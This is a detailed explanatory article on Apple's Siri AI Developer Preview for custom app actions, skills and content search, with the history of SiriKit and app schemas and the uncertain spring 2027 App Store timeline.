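# Apple's spring 2027 opening of App Store submissions for Siri AI app integrations

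## What Apple announced and what it held back

Siri AI is the rebuilt version of Siri, the assistant on Apple's phones, tablets, computers, watches and headsets. It runs on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Apple announced it in June 2026 and released it as a beta that September. On 3 November 2026, the company began letting any developer connect an app to it using the 27.3 betas, pre-release versions of Apple's operating systems. The maker of a restaurant app, for example, can now write a booking action that Siri AI carries out on request.

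The firm's customers cannot use that action yet. Apple says it will begin accepting App Store submissions with such features in spring 2027, but it has not given a date. It also says the terms and usage policies for these features are still to come, so developers are building them without having seen the rules.

### The announcement of 3 November

Apple published the news on its developer site at 10 a.m. Pacific time, two hours after it posted the betas, according to *Apple opens Siri AI to all developers* (Rijo, 2026). It called the scheme the Siri AI Developer Preview. In the passages of Apple's post quoted in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026), the central promise is that Siri AI "carries out any custom action you've built". Apple's examples were checking a delivery, booking a reservation and placing an order.

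Support for custom tasks is new. Until November, Siri AI could perform a task inside another company's app only if the task fitted an app schema, a template Apple had written for a common job. It could send a WhatsApp message, for example, but could not use a restaurant's own booking process. Apple also introduced app skills, which are written instructions inside an app for how Siri AI should combine several actions, and widened the range of app content that Siri AI can find.

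Developers need no new entitlement to try the Siri AI integrations, Rijo reported. An entitlement is a permission that Apple attaches to an app before the app may use a restricted feature. Apple has often used entitlements to control early access, but here it left testing open and kept control later, at the App Store.

Apple pitched the preview to developers as a way to gain customers. People turn to Siri AI every day, it wrote, "which means more customers can discover and use apps just by asking". Apple published no user numbers for the assistant and no count of the requests that lead to other companies' apps. The claim may well be true, but a restaurant deciding whether to pay for the programming work has no figures from Apple for estimating the return.

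The timing surprised some developers, including Greg Pierce, whom Tsai quoted. He had not expected App Intents to work with Siri AI in this way before Apple's next annual developers' conference. Apple started with its own apps and has begun adding the new abilities to 15 of them, including Mail, Maps, Notes and Photos, so that a user can ask, for example, for the coffee shop they visited last week.

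Quintet (2026) reported in *Apple Just Opened Siri AI to Every App, Here's What Changes* that customers should see the integrations "in a few months" and that App Store submissions open in the spring. The spring opening matters more for apps that reach their users through the App Store. Apple has set no specific date for customer availability or submissions, as EconoTimes noted in *Apple Opens Siri AI Preview for App Actions Across Four Systems* (2026).

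Apple plans to release iOS 27.3, the iPhone version of the software, to the public in December, according to MacDailyNews's *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026). This could cause confusion, since an iPhone owner may then have the finished operating system and the restaurant's app but still be unable to book a table through Siri AI. The version of the app that offers this action cannot go on sale until App Store submissions open in spring 2027.

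### Siri AI, intents and entities

The older Siri was best at short, fixed requests. In June, Apple (2026) described Siri AI as "an entirely new version" that can search a person's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about whatever is on the screen, look things up on the web and act across apps. Google's Gemini models power Siri AI, but it is not Gemini itself (Lovejoy, 2026). It runs partly on the device and partly on servers, and Apple rations part of the server work.

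A language model on its own only produces text, so to book a table it needs a way to run the restaurant app's code. Apple provides this through App Intents, a programming framework for describing, in a structured form, what an app can do and what it contains. Apple uses those descriptions in Siri, in Spotlight (the search function on its devices), and in Shortcuts, an app in which people build automated routines.

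Each description is either an intent or an entity. An intent is an action the app offers, such as "book a table". An entity is a piece of content the system can refer to, such as a particular restaurant or booking.

Suppose the restaurant firm has several branches. Its programmer defines an intent for booking and gives it a name, a short description and blanks for the branch, day, time and number of guests. The programmer also defines each branch as an entity, so that "the one on Harbour Street" can refer to a specific branch. The intent runs code that contacts the firm's booking system, probably the same code that already runs when a customer taps the button in the app.

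A customer then says, "Get me a table for four at the Harbour Street place on Friday at eight." Siri AI matches the request to the booking intent and fills in the restaurant, party size, day and time. The app's code runs, the booking system accepts or refuses the request, and the app returns the result, which Siri AI reports to the customer. If the booking itself is an entity, the customer can say "make it half past" and the system can link "it" to the booking.

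Anders Borum, another developer whom Tsai quoted, wrote that Apple had "mapped tool calling to app intents". Tool calling is the standard way of letting a language model act. A program gives the model a list of functions, each with a description and the values it needs. The model replies with the name of a function and the values to use, and ordinary software runs it. The restaurant therefore controls what happens once its code starts, but it has much less control over how the model interprets the wording of a request to choose the action and values. The booking system can't distinguish a misheard "Friday" from a correct one.

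### From the developer's computer to the customer's phone

Developers usually build an iPhone app on a Mac with Xcode, Apple's programming software, then send trial versions to testers through TestFlight, Apple's service for unreleased apps. Internal testers belong to the developer's own team, while external testers are invited outsiders. When the app seems ready, the developer submits it to App Review, where Apple checks every app and update against the App Review Guidelines, a published set of numbered rules. Approved apps can appear on the App Store, and developers can fix and resubmit rejected ones.

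The November preview covers the early part of that route. Developers and internal TestFlight testers can start now, but App Store users cannot use the integrations, AI Strides reported in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to Developers* (2026). *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) also distinguishes internal testing from the spring submissions. The same distinction applies to the restaurant's booking action.

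| Step | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Write the booking intent and the entities for each branch | Open to any developer |
| Try the action with Siri AI on a supported device | Open on the 27.3 betas for iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro |
| Give it to colleagues through TestFlight | Open to internal testers |
| Submit it to App Review | Waits for spring 2027 |
| Offer it to customers on the App Store | Waits for spring 2027 and for Apple's approval |

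Apple warns in its documentation that both the App Intents programming interface and Siri's behaviour may change during the preview, Rijo reported. The restaurant could therefore finish its booking action in December and have to rework it in March. That gives a small firm reason to build a rough version, learn which requests go wrong, and wait to refine it until Apple has published its terms.

### The terms still to come

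Rijo, who runs the marketing news site PPC Land, began his 4 November report with the open question: "What terms will Apple set before App Store submissions open?" The question covers the rules App Review will apply, the charges, the safeguards for users when Siri AI acts on their behalf, and the limits on who can use the actions.

Apple has made direct statements about some of these points. For others, it already has general app rules in force, which presumably cover Siri actions unless Apple writes an exception. The rest is inference, and the spring terms could contradict it.

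Review will mostly follow existing rules. The restaurant's app must already satisfy the App Review Guidelines, and it must still do so after adding a booking intent. Apple revised the Guidelines on 16 October, two and a half weeks before it opened the preview. *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) described changes aimed at harmful content and at "bait-and-switch" apps, whose developers deceive App Review about what they are offering. It is less clear how reviewers will examine a custom action. A reviewer can open every screen of a restaurant app in a few minutes, but cannot try every sentence a customer might say to Siri AI. Apple will therefore probably ask developers for something extra, perhaps a list of actions with sample requests, but this is a guess because Apple has not yet published its policy.

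Apple's only firm statement on charges is that it intends to sell expanded access to people who make heavy use of Siri AI's server-based features. Radar Digital, in *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026), found no price, allowance or starting date. The best guide to what developers will pay is Apple's existing terms, which apply a commission to digital goods and services. In the European Union, for instance, Apple's *Latest News* set out new business terms, with key changes due to take effect on 1 October 2026, that include a 5% commission on digital transactions in apps distributed outside the App Store. If Apple applies the same principle to Siri AI, a restaurant would pay no commission on a table booked through it, because a meal is not a digital good, but the seller of a film rental would pay the usual commission.

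Apple might not carry the principle over to Siri AI unchanged. It presented the preview as a new way for businesses to reach customers, and companies that send customers to businesses often charge for it. The existing commission depends on what the customer buys, not on how the customer arrived, so a fee for bookings that begin with Siri AI would be a new kind of charge. Apple has not announced such a fee, but without the terms, developers cannot rule one out.

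The evidence about safeguards is the thinnest. The preview is meant for both restaurant bookings and paid orders, and an order placed and paid for in error is worse than a table booked for the wrong night. AI Strides judged in November that the real-world reliability of the integrations was still unverified, which is fair, since customers have not had them. EconoTimes reported that Apple's annual filing to investors warned that AI agents may act without authorization. That warning gives developers little information about what Apple will require. It leaves open when Siri AI must ask the customer to confirm, and whether Apple, the restaurant or the customer bears the cost of a mistake. Given the filing, the usage policies will probably deal with confirmation at least.

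The limits on use are the best documented of the four, because they already apply to Siri AI and so to any app action that depends on it. A user needs a device that supports Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features, set to a supported language. Children under 13 cannot use Siri AI. Some server-based features have daily limits, but Apple has not published a fixed number of requests. Siri AI is unavailable on iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch in the European Union. Apple says it is in talks with the European authorities but has not said when the restriction will end. Rui Carmo, a European writer whom Tsai quoted, found the invitation to "any developer" "vaguely insulting" because of the EU restriction.

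These limits apply now, and Apple could relax some of them by spring. If it does not, a restaurant in Montreal will be able to take bookings through Siri AI in French, but a restaurant in Lyon that builds the same action will have no local customers who can use it on their iPhones.

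## How Siri worked with other companies' apps before November 2026

Apple first let other companies' apps work with Siri in 2016, almost five years after Siri's launch, and has widened that access several times since. Most of the additions reached customers about three months after Apple announced them, but one took more than two years. Developers can use this record to judge how far to trust the spring 2027 date.

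### SiriKit and its fixed list

Apple opened Siri to other companies' apps on 13 June 2016 with SiriKit, a programming framework for iOS 10. Apple (2016) said it would cover messaging, phone calls, photo search, ride booking, personal payments, workouts and some controls in cars. Siri interpreted the user's request and passed it to the app to carry out. MacRumors' *Apple Opens Siri to Third-Party Developers With iOS 10* gave the example "WeChat Kevin and tell him I'll be late", for which Siri identified the recipient and the message, and WeChat sent it. Developers of apps outside these categories, such as recipe or clothes shopping apps, could not use SiriKit.

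Developers could start work the same day, and customers got the feature when iOS 10 came out in September. By then Apple could point to well-known companies. Apple's *Hey Siri, send John $10* (2016) previewed payments through Square Cash and Monzo and messages through WhatsApp and LinkedIn. Apple's *Hey Siri, book me a ride* (2016) previewed rides with Uber and Lyft and calls on Skype and Vonage.

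Apple withdrew some of this support in 2021. It emailed developers that several types of Siri request would stop working in iOS 15, and according to 9to5Mac's *Some Siri commands for third-party apps will stop working with iOS 15* it gave no reason. ChannelNews' *Apple Axes 22 Third-Party Siri Integrations* listed ride booking, bill payment and photo search among the removed integrations. Customers who tried one of these commands would hear that Siri could not support the request. Apple's *Ride Booking* documentation still describes how to offer rides through Maps, Shortcuts and Siri Suggestions, but a firm that had paid for the spoken version in 2016 could no longer use it after 2021.

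### App Intents and fixed phrases

App Intents arrived with iOS 16, which Apple announced in June 2022 and released that September. It let developers define any action, so a restaurant could write one for booking a table. In *Bring your app to Siri* (2024), Daniel Niemeyer, a software engineer on Siri, recommended it to developers whose apps fell outside SiriKit's list.

To run such an action by voice, the customer had to say one of the phrases the developer had written in advance, an arrangement Apple calls App Shortcuts. Each app could offer up to ten of these actions, as an Apple engineer confirmed in the developer forum thread *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*. "Book a table" might work if the developer had included it, but "Get me a table for four at the Harbour Street place on Friday at eight" probably would not.

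### The actions Apple showed in June 2024

On 10 June 2024, Apple promised to remove that limit. It introduced Apple Intelligence, a system that would combine generative models with a device's information about its owner and include a new Siri (Apple, 2024). Apple World Today reported Apple's promise that Siri would take "hundreds of new actions" in and across Apple's and other companies' apps. In Apple's demonstration, a woman asked about her mother's flight and lunch plans, and Siri found the answers in Mail and Messages.

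Apple did this through app schemas, which it at first called assistant schemas. In a session for developers that month, Niemeyer said Apple's models "are trained to expect an intent with a particular shape". The shape is a set of inputs and outputs. Apple had defined schemas for over 100 actions, such as creating a photo album or sending an email, and sorted them into twelve domains.

To use a schema, a programmer adds one line to an intent, naming the schema it follows. Apple's programming software then checks that the code matches the schema. When Niemeyer labelled the pictures in his sample app as photo entities, the app would not build until he added a missing property, which records whether a photo has suggested edits. Developers can add extras, such as a colour for an album, but they can't leave out anything the schema requires.

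On the customer's device, a request goes first to Apple's models, which choose the schema that best matches it. The system then looks in what Apple calls a toolbox, which holds the intents from every installed app, grouped by schema. It picks an intent, runs the app's code and presents the result. Niemeyer's example was Darkroom, a photo editor, whose users would be able to say "Apply a cinematic preset to the photo I took of Mary yesterday".

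Developers did not have to do any work on language, because Apple had already trained and tested its models on each schema. The list was closed because the models chose among schemas and could not choose an action that lacked one.

Developers could run their new actions in the Shortcuts app, but not yet with Siri. Niemeyer told them that the same code would automatically work with Siri "in the future" but did not say when.

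### Two years of delay

Apple announced the new Siri features without giving an exact release date in writing, as TechRadar's *Apple officially delays the AI-infused Siri* pointed out. The spring 2025 date that people often say the new Siri missed was a forecast by Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg reporter who covers Apple's unannounced plans. He expected testing to begin in January and the full version to arrive with iOS 18.4, according to MacRumors' *New Siri Experience With Apple Intelligence Likely to Debut in Spring 2025*.

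On 7 March 2025 Apple conceded that it was late. TidBITS's *Apple Delays “More Personalized” Siri* (2025) reproduced the statement that Apple spokeswoman Jacqueline Roy gave the blogger John Gruber: "It's going to take us longer than we thought". Apple now expected to release the features "in the coming year".

In Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025), Gruber correctly inferred from this that Apple expected to miss even iOS 18.5 and 18.6. He took the original schedule to be the year that began in June 2024, so a release in either version would have been on time and Apple would have had no need to say anything. Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025) reported that Apple had also taken down the video of a 2024 advertisement for the features, and that people inside and outside the company doubted it could meet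 even the revised goal.

Apple did not release Siri's in-app actions at its June 2025 conference. "The silence surrounding Siri was deafening," Dipanjan Chatterjee, an analyst at Forrester Research, told Fortune (2025). 9to5Mac quoted a note in Apple's developer documentation that in-app actions were "in development" and would come with "a future software update". Niemeyer had invited developers to start building for them a year earlier.

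That August, Gurman reported that Apple was testing the new Siri with Uber, AllTrails, Threads, Temu, Amazon, YouTube, Facebook, WhatsApp and a few games, according to MacRumors' *Apple Testing Revamped Siri With Apps Like Uber and YouTube* (2025). He expected a release in spring 2026, but that spring also passed without one. Customers had sued Apple for false advertising, and the company agreed to pay $250 million to settle, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27's Biggest New Feature Has 'Beta' Label* (May 2026).

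Apple missed its revised deadline of "the coming year" by half a year if the phrase meant the twelve months from March 2025, but narrowly met it if the phrase meant the calendar year 2026.

### Siri AI and the thirteen domains

On 8 June 2026, Apple started again under a new name, Siri AI, which it gave developers to test and promised to customers in beta "later this year" (Apple, 2026). Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) noted that Apple was delivering what it had promised in 2024, while its rivals had moved on to agents, which carry out longer tasks on their own.

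For other companies' apps, the rules were still those of 2024. An app had to fit a schema. In Apple's *App schema domains*, the documentation for the system, the example is an email app that marks one of its intents as "create draft", after which Siri knows it can use that intent to start a new email. Thirteen domains work with Siri:

- audio
- calendar
- camera
- clock
- files
- mail
- maps
- messages
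- notes
- phone
- photos
- reminders
- system and in-app search

Apple makes its own app in each of the first twelve categories, so developers of rival calendar or note-taking apps had a suitable category. Shops, banks, airlines and restaurants did not. Any app can use the search domain, as Apple's *System and in-app search* explains, but only for searching and opening content.

The documentation has eight more domains, including books, journaling and spreadsheets, whose schemas work in Shortcuts but not with Siri. Apple confirmed this in a reply in the thread *Shortcut-specific domains?*. In 2024, Niemeyer had named books and spreadsheets as examples of the new domains when he said that schema-based actions would work with Siri in future. Apple's reply must have been unwelcome news to some developers, since anyone who had adopted the books schemas on that advice had waited two years for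 support that Siri AI did not provide.

A case that developers discussed on Apple's forum in June best shows what happened to an app outside the list. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, zulfishah asked whether ordinary App Intents were enough for the new Siri. Another developer answered with Apple's own sample code, a hiking app in which each trail is an entity. No domain covers trails. If a walker asks which of two saved trails is shorter, the models find no matching schema, so the request never reaches the hiking app, even if the app has a working intent for comparing trails.

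That developer's conclusion that there was "no supported path" was a little too strong. The hiking app could still offer up to ten actions through fixed phrases. It could also adopt the search schema, which would let Siri pass a query to the app's own search after finding nothing itself. A contributor called quasistoic suggested a more elaborate workaround: build a chatbot into the app and present it to Siri as someone to message, so that Siri could "text" it and the chatbot would do the job. Quasistoic hadn't tested this.

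Apple's engineers insisted that actions needed schemas. When svoest asked in *Questions for App Intents & Siri Q&A* whether developers could define their own, an engineer replied, "No, schemas are system-defined." The engineer explained that schemas help the system confirm actions with side effects and decide what it may do while a device is locked.

Developers got contradictory advice on whether an app's entities had to fit a schema for Siri AI to find them. The engineer who answered svoest said they did, but according to quasistoic, engineers at another session repeatedly said they did not. In the passage Tsai quoted from Apple's November announcement, Apple said Siri AI can "now" find any entity in the Spotlight index, "not just the ones that fit an existing schema", which suggests that entities had needed a schema until then.

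SiriKit's status was also unclear. Tech Times' *WWDC 2026* (2026) reported a formal notice giving developers two to three years to move off it. But when a developer asked in *SiriKit + App Name Synonyms* whether Apple had deprecated SiriKit, the engineer who replied recommended App Intents without answering yes or no. In *Do we need to migrate SiriKit INIntent to AppIntent for Siri AI?*, an engineer said that most SiriKit actions still worked with Siri AI but lacked many of the new features. The engineer advised adding schemas and keeping SiriKit for devices without Siri AI. A messaging company that followed this advice would maintain two versions of the same feature.

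### The September release and the missing apps

Siri AI reached customers on 14 September 2026 with iOS 27, still in beta and with gaps in the European Union and China. In his review that day, *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci called its models "subpar compared to the competition" for anything beyond a simple query. He thought its advantages included being able to act in the apps people already use. That advantage depends on which apps take part, and several of the biggest had not done so.

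Six days before the release, The New York Times reported that Google's Gmail and Meta's WhatsApp did not work with the version of Siri AI then available to developers, and that Amazon's shopping app had minimal support (reprinted in The Star as *Key app developers have yet to embrace Apple’s new Siri AI*). When asked to find something in WhatsApp, Siri AI replied that it had no access to the app. When asked to order paper towels, it opened Amazon's app and searched for them but did not place the order.

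As the digital-rights group EFF has noted, people have long been able to send WhatsApp messages by voice with Siri because the app uses SiriKit. But Siri's new ability to search a person's conversations for an answer did not work with WhatsApp.

None of the three companies gave a reason. Google and Meta declined to comment, and Amazon did not immediately say whether it planned to do more. The explanations in the article come from the reporter and other people. All three companies have their own assistants to protect. Google lets people search Gmail by asking Gemini, and Amazon is promoting Alexa+, so integrating with Siri would help their customers get used to a competitor. Eric Seufert, who analyses mobile advertising, expected developers to ask how much integration "whittle[s] away at my relationship with the consumer". Another worry was that smaller firms would lose the chance to charge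 for their own AI features.

These motives are plausible and could explain the silence, but the companies may also not have finished the work. David Barnard of RevenueCat, which helps companies manage app subscriptions, expected "a spectrum of who plays ball and who doesn't". Carolina Milanesi, an analyst at Creative Strategies, thought patchy support was the worst outcome, because customers who can't tell which requests will work stop making them.

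The trade publication PYMNTS asked Apple for comment but did not immediately get a reply, according to its report *Early Apple Siri AI Can’t Read Gmail or WhatsApp Messages*. The same report said Siri AI could act in more than 300,000 apps. That count might well include Amazon's app, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism because it doesn't show how much each app allows Siri AI to do.

Five of the eight apps that Gurman named in August 2025 belong to Google, Meta or Amazon. If his report was right, Apple had been testing with WhatsApp and Amazon for at least a year by the launch, yet neither had fully committed. Apple's custom actions from November address a different problem from the reluctance of large companies. They help businesses such as restaurants that want to take part but have no schema to use, whereas WhatsApp could already use the messages domain.

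### How far to trust a spring date

| Stage | Announced | Reached customers | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiriKit | June 2016 | September 2016 | About 3 months |
| App Intents | June 2022 | September 2022 | About 3 months |
| In-app actions through schemas | June 2024 | September 2026, as a beta | About 27 months |
| Siri AI | June 2026 | September 2026, as a beta | About 3 months |
| Custom actions | November 2026 | App Store submissions promised for spring 2027 | About 5 to 7 months, if Apple keeps to it |

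A repeat of the 2024 failure and its 27-month wait seems unlikely. The warning sign in June 2024 was that developers could test only in Shortcuts, because the Siri half of the feature was not ready for them. When Apple announced SiriKit and Siri AI, developers could start testing with Siri the same day. The November preview is like those quicker cases, because developers already have custom actions running with Siri AI on beta software.

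This date is also more credible because Apple set it. Gurman had forecast a new Siri for the two springs that passed without one. Apple promised SiriKit for autumn and Siri AI for "later this year", and it met both dates. Its doubtful promise is "the coming year", which it made when it was already in trouble.

The earlier launches are a poor guide in one respect. With schemas, Apple had decided in advance what each action would look like. This time, Apple has to finish its terms and usage policies as well as the software, and reviewers have to be ready to apply those rules to actions that Apple did not design. Legal work or App Review could therefore cause a delay even if the code is ready.

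Spring runs until late June, and Apple usually holds its developers' conference early that month, so it could open submissions there and still be on time. A restaurant would be wise to plan for June, though submissions could open as early as March.

Apple's history raises more doubt about what it will accept than about when. Apple cut 22 SiriKit commands after five years, and it left the books and spreadsheet schemas out of Siri AI after using those domains as examples in 2024. Developers can reasonably expect to submit something by the end of June, but it is riskier to assume that every action working in the December beta will still be allowed by then.

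## What the November preview lets an app do

Apple built the preview on App Intents, so developers who have already used it to describe their app's actions and content have done much of the work. An app can adopt custom actions, skills or the wider content search without the others. A shopping app could let Siri AI find its products without offering any actions.

### Custom actions

In *Finally, Apple Frees us from Domains*, Morgan (2026) described what the change means for Elite Hoops, his app for basketball coaches. The app already had one intent for creating a player and another for opening a team. A coach could say a phrase Morgan had written in advance, "add a player to a team in Elite Hoops", and Siri would ask for the team, name, position and jersey number.

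With the preview, the coach should be able to tell Siri AI in one request that Maya is joining the Tigers as a point guard, number 12, and ask to see the team afterwards. Siri AI would find the Tigers, fill in Maya's details, and run the first intent and then the second. Morgan based this example on the design, as he had not yet converted his app. He was delighted that Apple "didn't have to invent a basketball domain first".

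A programmer can make an intent available to Siri AI as a tool by adding the label `@AppIntent(.tool)`, AI Strides reported. An intent that already follows a schema in one of the thirteen Siri domains doesn't need the label. When the programmer builds the app, the compiler generates information about its intents and entities for Siri and other parts of the system, according to Apple's documentation. Siri AI uses that information and does not read the app's code.

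In an online question session on 5 November, Apple's engineers said they had not switched on every existing intent automatically because they wanted developers to test each one before offering it. They said an intent written for a fixed phrase could work for an obvious request and fail on an unusual one. These answers come from Gubarenko's (2026) notes, *Apple Intelligence Group Lab 11/5/26*, which paraphrase the engineers and, he says, may contain mistakes.

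A custom action can take several values from one sentence, including free text. A restaurant app could add a field for special requests, which Siri AI could fill with "by the window, if possible". Siri AI uses each field's title and description to decide which value goes there and in what units. A field titled "size" could refer to the table or the party, so "number of guests" is safer. Siri AI can also group related details, such as those of a flight search, into a temporary entity used only for that request.

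Each app can offer up to 40 custom actions. The engineers advised developers to offer only as many as people need and to give each a single clear purpose, such as searching for a product or adding it to a cart. The restaurant will need far fewer than 40, but a large bank might reach the limit and have to choose which services customers can use by voice.

Anders Borum, who welcomed the change, ran into a related problem. In a post that Tsai quoted, he wrote that one intent often works well both in Shortcuts and as a tool for Siri AI, but sometimes a developer wants a separate intent for each. He asked Apple for a way to expose an intent only to Siri AI. The request makes sense because someone building a routine in Shortcuts can see every option in a menu and set it by hand, while a model does better with a few tools it can easily tell apart. If the restaurant writes a simpler booking intent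 for Siri AI, its customers may find two nearly identical booking actions in Shortcuts.

Voorhees (2026), in *Notes from Apple's Siri AI Labs*, reported that Apple still considers schemas a developer's best chance of getting Siri to respond, because Apple has already made sure they work. The title of Morgan's post therefore slightly overstates the change. Developers no longer need a domain, but they should still use one if it suits their app.

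An action can run without opening the app. A developer can put the intent in an extension, a small separate part of the app that generally starts faster than the full app, though the engineers didn't promise a particular speed. Voorhees reported that developers can also design the panel where Siri shows information from their app.

Siri AI does its share of the work on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI requests, so custom actions do not work offline in the preview. A coach in a gym with no signal could not add Maya to the team through Siri AI, even if Elite Hoops stores the team list on the phone.

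### Content in Spotlight's semantic index

Siri AI has to find the right restaurant branch before it can book a table at "the Harbour Street place". Apps can add their entities to the device's Spotlight index, where the system can search them. The index is semantic, so a search can match by meaning as well as spelling. For example, a search for "trainers" could find shoes that the shop lists as "sneakers".

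*Teaching Siri to talk about your favorite walks in Walk Mate* (Degirmenci, 2026) shows the programming involved. Walk Mate saves walking routes, and Degirmenci made each favourite route an entity that Spotlight can index. He added the route's name to its search keywords, so a search for "Berlin" finds a walk named Berlin. He also declared the name as a property that Siri can say aloud. He stored the coordinates of the starting point, which he needed to pass the walk to Maps, but left out the rest of the route. Siri AI could therefore use the entity to direct a walker to the start, but not to answer a question about the steepest stretch.

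In September, Degirmenci wrote that Siri on iOS 27 was "supposed to be able to talk about" app content that has no schema. The November preview confirms this for walks, shoes and restaurant branches.

Developers can restrict which content Siri AI sees, keep some properties internal and require authentication for sensitive ones, AI Strides reported. A restaurant app might index branches and a customer's upcoming bookings, but not staff notes about that customer.

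### Sending the favourite sneakers

Apple's documentation gives an example of a complex request that uses two companies' apps (quoted in Viticci, 2026, *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious*). A person says, "Hey Siri, send my favorite sneakers to my partner", and adds the name of a messaging app. Apple describes the steps only briefly, but its other documentation and its engineers' answers make it possible to fill in most of the detail.

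Siri AI first searches for the shoes. A shopping app supplies them if its developer has indexed the person's favourites and marked them as such, so that Siri AI can tell them from shoes the person only looked at. The app needs no custom action for this step.

Siri AI then identifies the user's partner and finds them in Contacts. The user doesn't have to give a name, and the shopping app isn't involved in this step.

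The shoe entity then has to move from the shop's app to another company's messaging app, which was not built to handle it. The shop's developer therefore has to provide a version that other apps accept. Apple's documentation describes a way to do this by converting an app's entities into standard system types. The conversion is older than the preview. WWDCNotes' *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* lists content transfer and actions across apps among the subjects of an Apple session from June. With the November preview, Siri AI can now find and send the shoe entity even though shoes fit no Siri domain.

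Finally, Siri AI runs the messaging app's intent for sending a message, with the partner as the recipient and the shoes as the content. Messaging has its own domain, so the app may well have had this intent before November.

Apple's account covers the easy case, in which each search has one answer. A person may have six favourite pairs, or favourites in two shopping apps, and the partner may have both a work number and a private one. Siri AI then has to ask which one the person means, or guess. The person named only the messaging app, so Siri AI has to work out the rest.

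The request also depends on both companies. For instance, if Amazon does not index its customers' favourites, the messaging app cannot make up for it.

### How an app skill works

In June a developer asked Apple on its forum, in the thread *App Intents*, how Siri AI would chain several intents to fulfil one compound request. Apple's engineers answered in November that Siri AI can chain tools on its own and needs no special instructions for the developer's example, which involved sneakers. They recommended a skill when the model needs knowledge of the app's field or when the right sequence of steps varies between requests.

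A skill is a text file named `SKILL.md`. The developer writes it in Markdown, a simple way of formatting plain text, and begins with a name and a description. The instructions follow in ordinary language. The restaurant's might look like this:

```
---
name: group-booking
description: Help customers plan and book a meal for a large group.
---
Find out how many people are coming before looking for a table.
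Use the table search tool first, then the booking tool.
If the branch is full, suggest another time at the same branch.
Do not book a different branch without asking.
```

In Xcode, the developer adds a Skills Bundle to the app and gives each skill its own folder in the bundle. Apple suggests using skills to explain which intent suits each step, what order to use the intents in, how to tell similar intents or entities apart, and what to avoid.

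Morgan drafted a skill for coaches who want to find, review and share plays and drills. He told Siri AI to add to a coach's existing notes unless the coach asks to replace them. He also told it to distinguish a reusable drill from the copy in one day's practice, so that feedback goes on the right one. The intent for editing notes could change either, and the intent alone would not give a model a good way to tell which one a coach meant by "that drill".

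Viticci searched the beta's firmware to see how Siri AI reads these files. The component that works out the steps of a request is called the "agentic planner" in Apple's code, and he found four new tools in it. By his descriptions, two of them are really stores of information. Suppose a customer with the restaurant's app open asks for a birthday dinner for eleven:

1. `available_skills` gives Siri AI a list of the skills it can choose from, with their names and descriptions but without the full text. One entry is the restaurant's group-booking skill.
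2. Siri AI judges that the description fits the request and uses `view_skill` to load the instructions.
3. `activated_skill_instructions` holds those instructions for the current turn of the conversation, while Siri AI searches for tables.
4. `get_skill_response` receives the result or a follow-up question, such as whether the group would accept two tables side by side.

Apple presumably designed it this way to limit how much text the language model has to process. The skills from every app on a phone could run to hundreds of pages, nearly all of them irrelevant to a birthday dinner. The one-line description therefore matters as much as the instructions. If the restaurant described its skill as "Useful dining help", Siri AI might never load it.

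Siri AI may not follow a skill even after loading it. Apple's documentation suggests using a skill to set the order of steps, but according to Gubarenko's notes, the engineers stressed that a skill does not guarantee the order or prevent Siri AI from calling a tool directly. They advised developers who need an exact sequence to build it into a single tool. If the restaurant requires a deposit from large groups before it confirms a table, it should put the deposit and the booking in the same intent, because Siri AI might not follow an instruction in a skill to take the deposit first.

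Siri AI can make up to 32 tool calls within a skill. A coach's request to update the notes on 50 drills would exceed that limit if each drill took a separate call. The engineers recommended writing intents that accept many items at once for such jobs. They also told developers to refer to tools in a skill by plain names, such as "get car tool", rather than by their names in the code.

The first beta included three of Apple's own skills, including one for selecting and editing text in Notes. Viticci found that Apple's instructions for managing files compare its tools to bash commands, which programmers type to move and search files. The model's training data probably included many of these commands, so the comparison may have been the quickest way to explain an unfamiliar tool. Other developers could use the same technique.

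The file format comes from outside Apple, and Viticci identified it as the Agent Skills specification. Voorhees compared Apple's skills to those in Codex and Claude Code, two AI programming assistants. Steve Troughton-Smith, a developer whom Tsai quoted, said the preview was "exactly what I was looking for" and expected agents such as Claude and Codex to be able to use the files too. If he is right, developers could get some use from the skills they write for Siri AI even if Apple changes its plans.

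### When the customer doesn't name the app

With App Shortcuts, the customer had to name the app in every request, but the preview relaxes this requirement. Benjamin Mayo of 9to5Mac, in a report of 3 November that Tsai quoted, gave the example of a ride-sharing app with a Live Activity, the panel that shows a ride's progress on the phone's screen. If the passenger says "change the ride address", Siri AI interprets the request as meant for the app running the Live Activity.

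Siri AI can also use an app's custom actions without the customer naming it if the app is open on the screen or already part of the conversation, AI Strides reported. Gubarenko's notes add a third case, when a search has just returned one of the app's entities. Otherwise, the customer has to name the app.

Suppose a customer asks Siri AI for a table "at the Harbour Street place" without naming the restaurant's app. The request should work if the app is on screen. Otherwise, it will probably work only if Siri AI searches the index and finds the Harbour Street branch there. The restaurant therefore has a reason to index its branches, even though it mainly wants to take bookings.

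For schema-based intents, Siri AI's choice of app also depends on which app the person has used for the same task before. Developers can help by reporting to the system when someone does the task by hand in their app. The engineers didn't describe Siri AI using this history for custom actions, or any setting that lets people choose a default app for those actions.

| | Fixed phrase (App Shortcut) | Intent that follows a schema | Custom action |
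|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks it covers | Any, up to ten per app | Those for which Apple has written a template | Any, up to 40 per app |
| What the customer says | A phrase the developer has written | Their own words | Their own words |
| How Siri finds the app | The phrase includes its name | By its name or the customer's past use | By its name or its place in the current context |
| Who tests the wording | The developer | Mostly Apple | The developer |

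### Testing an integration

The expansion came two months after the release of iOS 27. Viticci took that speed as a sign that Apple had built a flexible system that becomes more useful "simply by virtue of giving it more tools". Jason Snell quoted that judgement in *Siri AI keeps on improving* (Six Colors, 2026) and was glad to see some urgency from Apple after it had "lost two years".

Viticci is probably right about the design, since Apple could not have trained its models on every restaurant and basketball app as it did on each schema. But with custom actions, Apple has left much of the testing to developers.

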